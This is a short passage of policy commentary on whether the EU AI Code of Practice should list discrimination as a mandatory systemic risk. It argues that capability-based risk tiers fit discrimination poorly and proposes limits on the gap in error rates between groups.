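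Adding discrimination to the EU's mandatory list would ensure that every signatory assessed it in full. But the Code requires the risk tiers for listed risks to be based on a model's capabilities, which would suit discrimination badly. A crude model can discriminate more than an advanced one, so the advanced model could be placed in the more dangerous tier even if it discriminated less. A limit on the difference in error rates between groups of applicants would make more sense. The Code already allows such a limit while discrimination is off the list, provided the signatory has identified it as a systemic risk.
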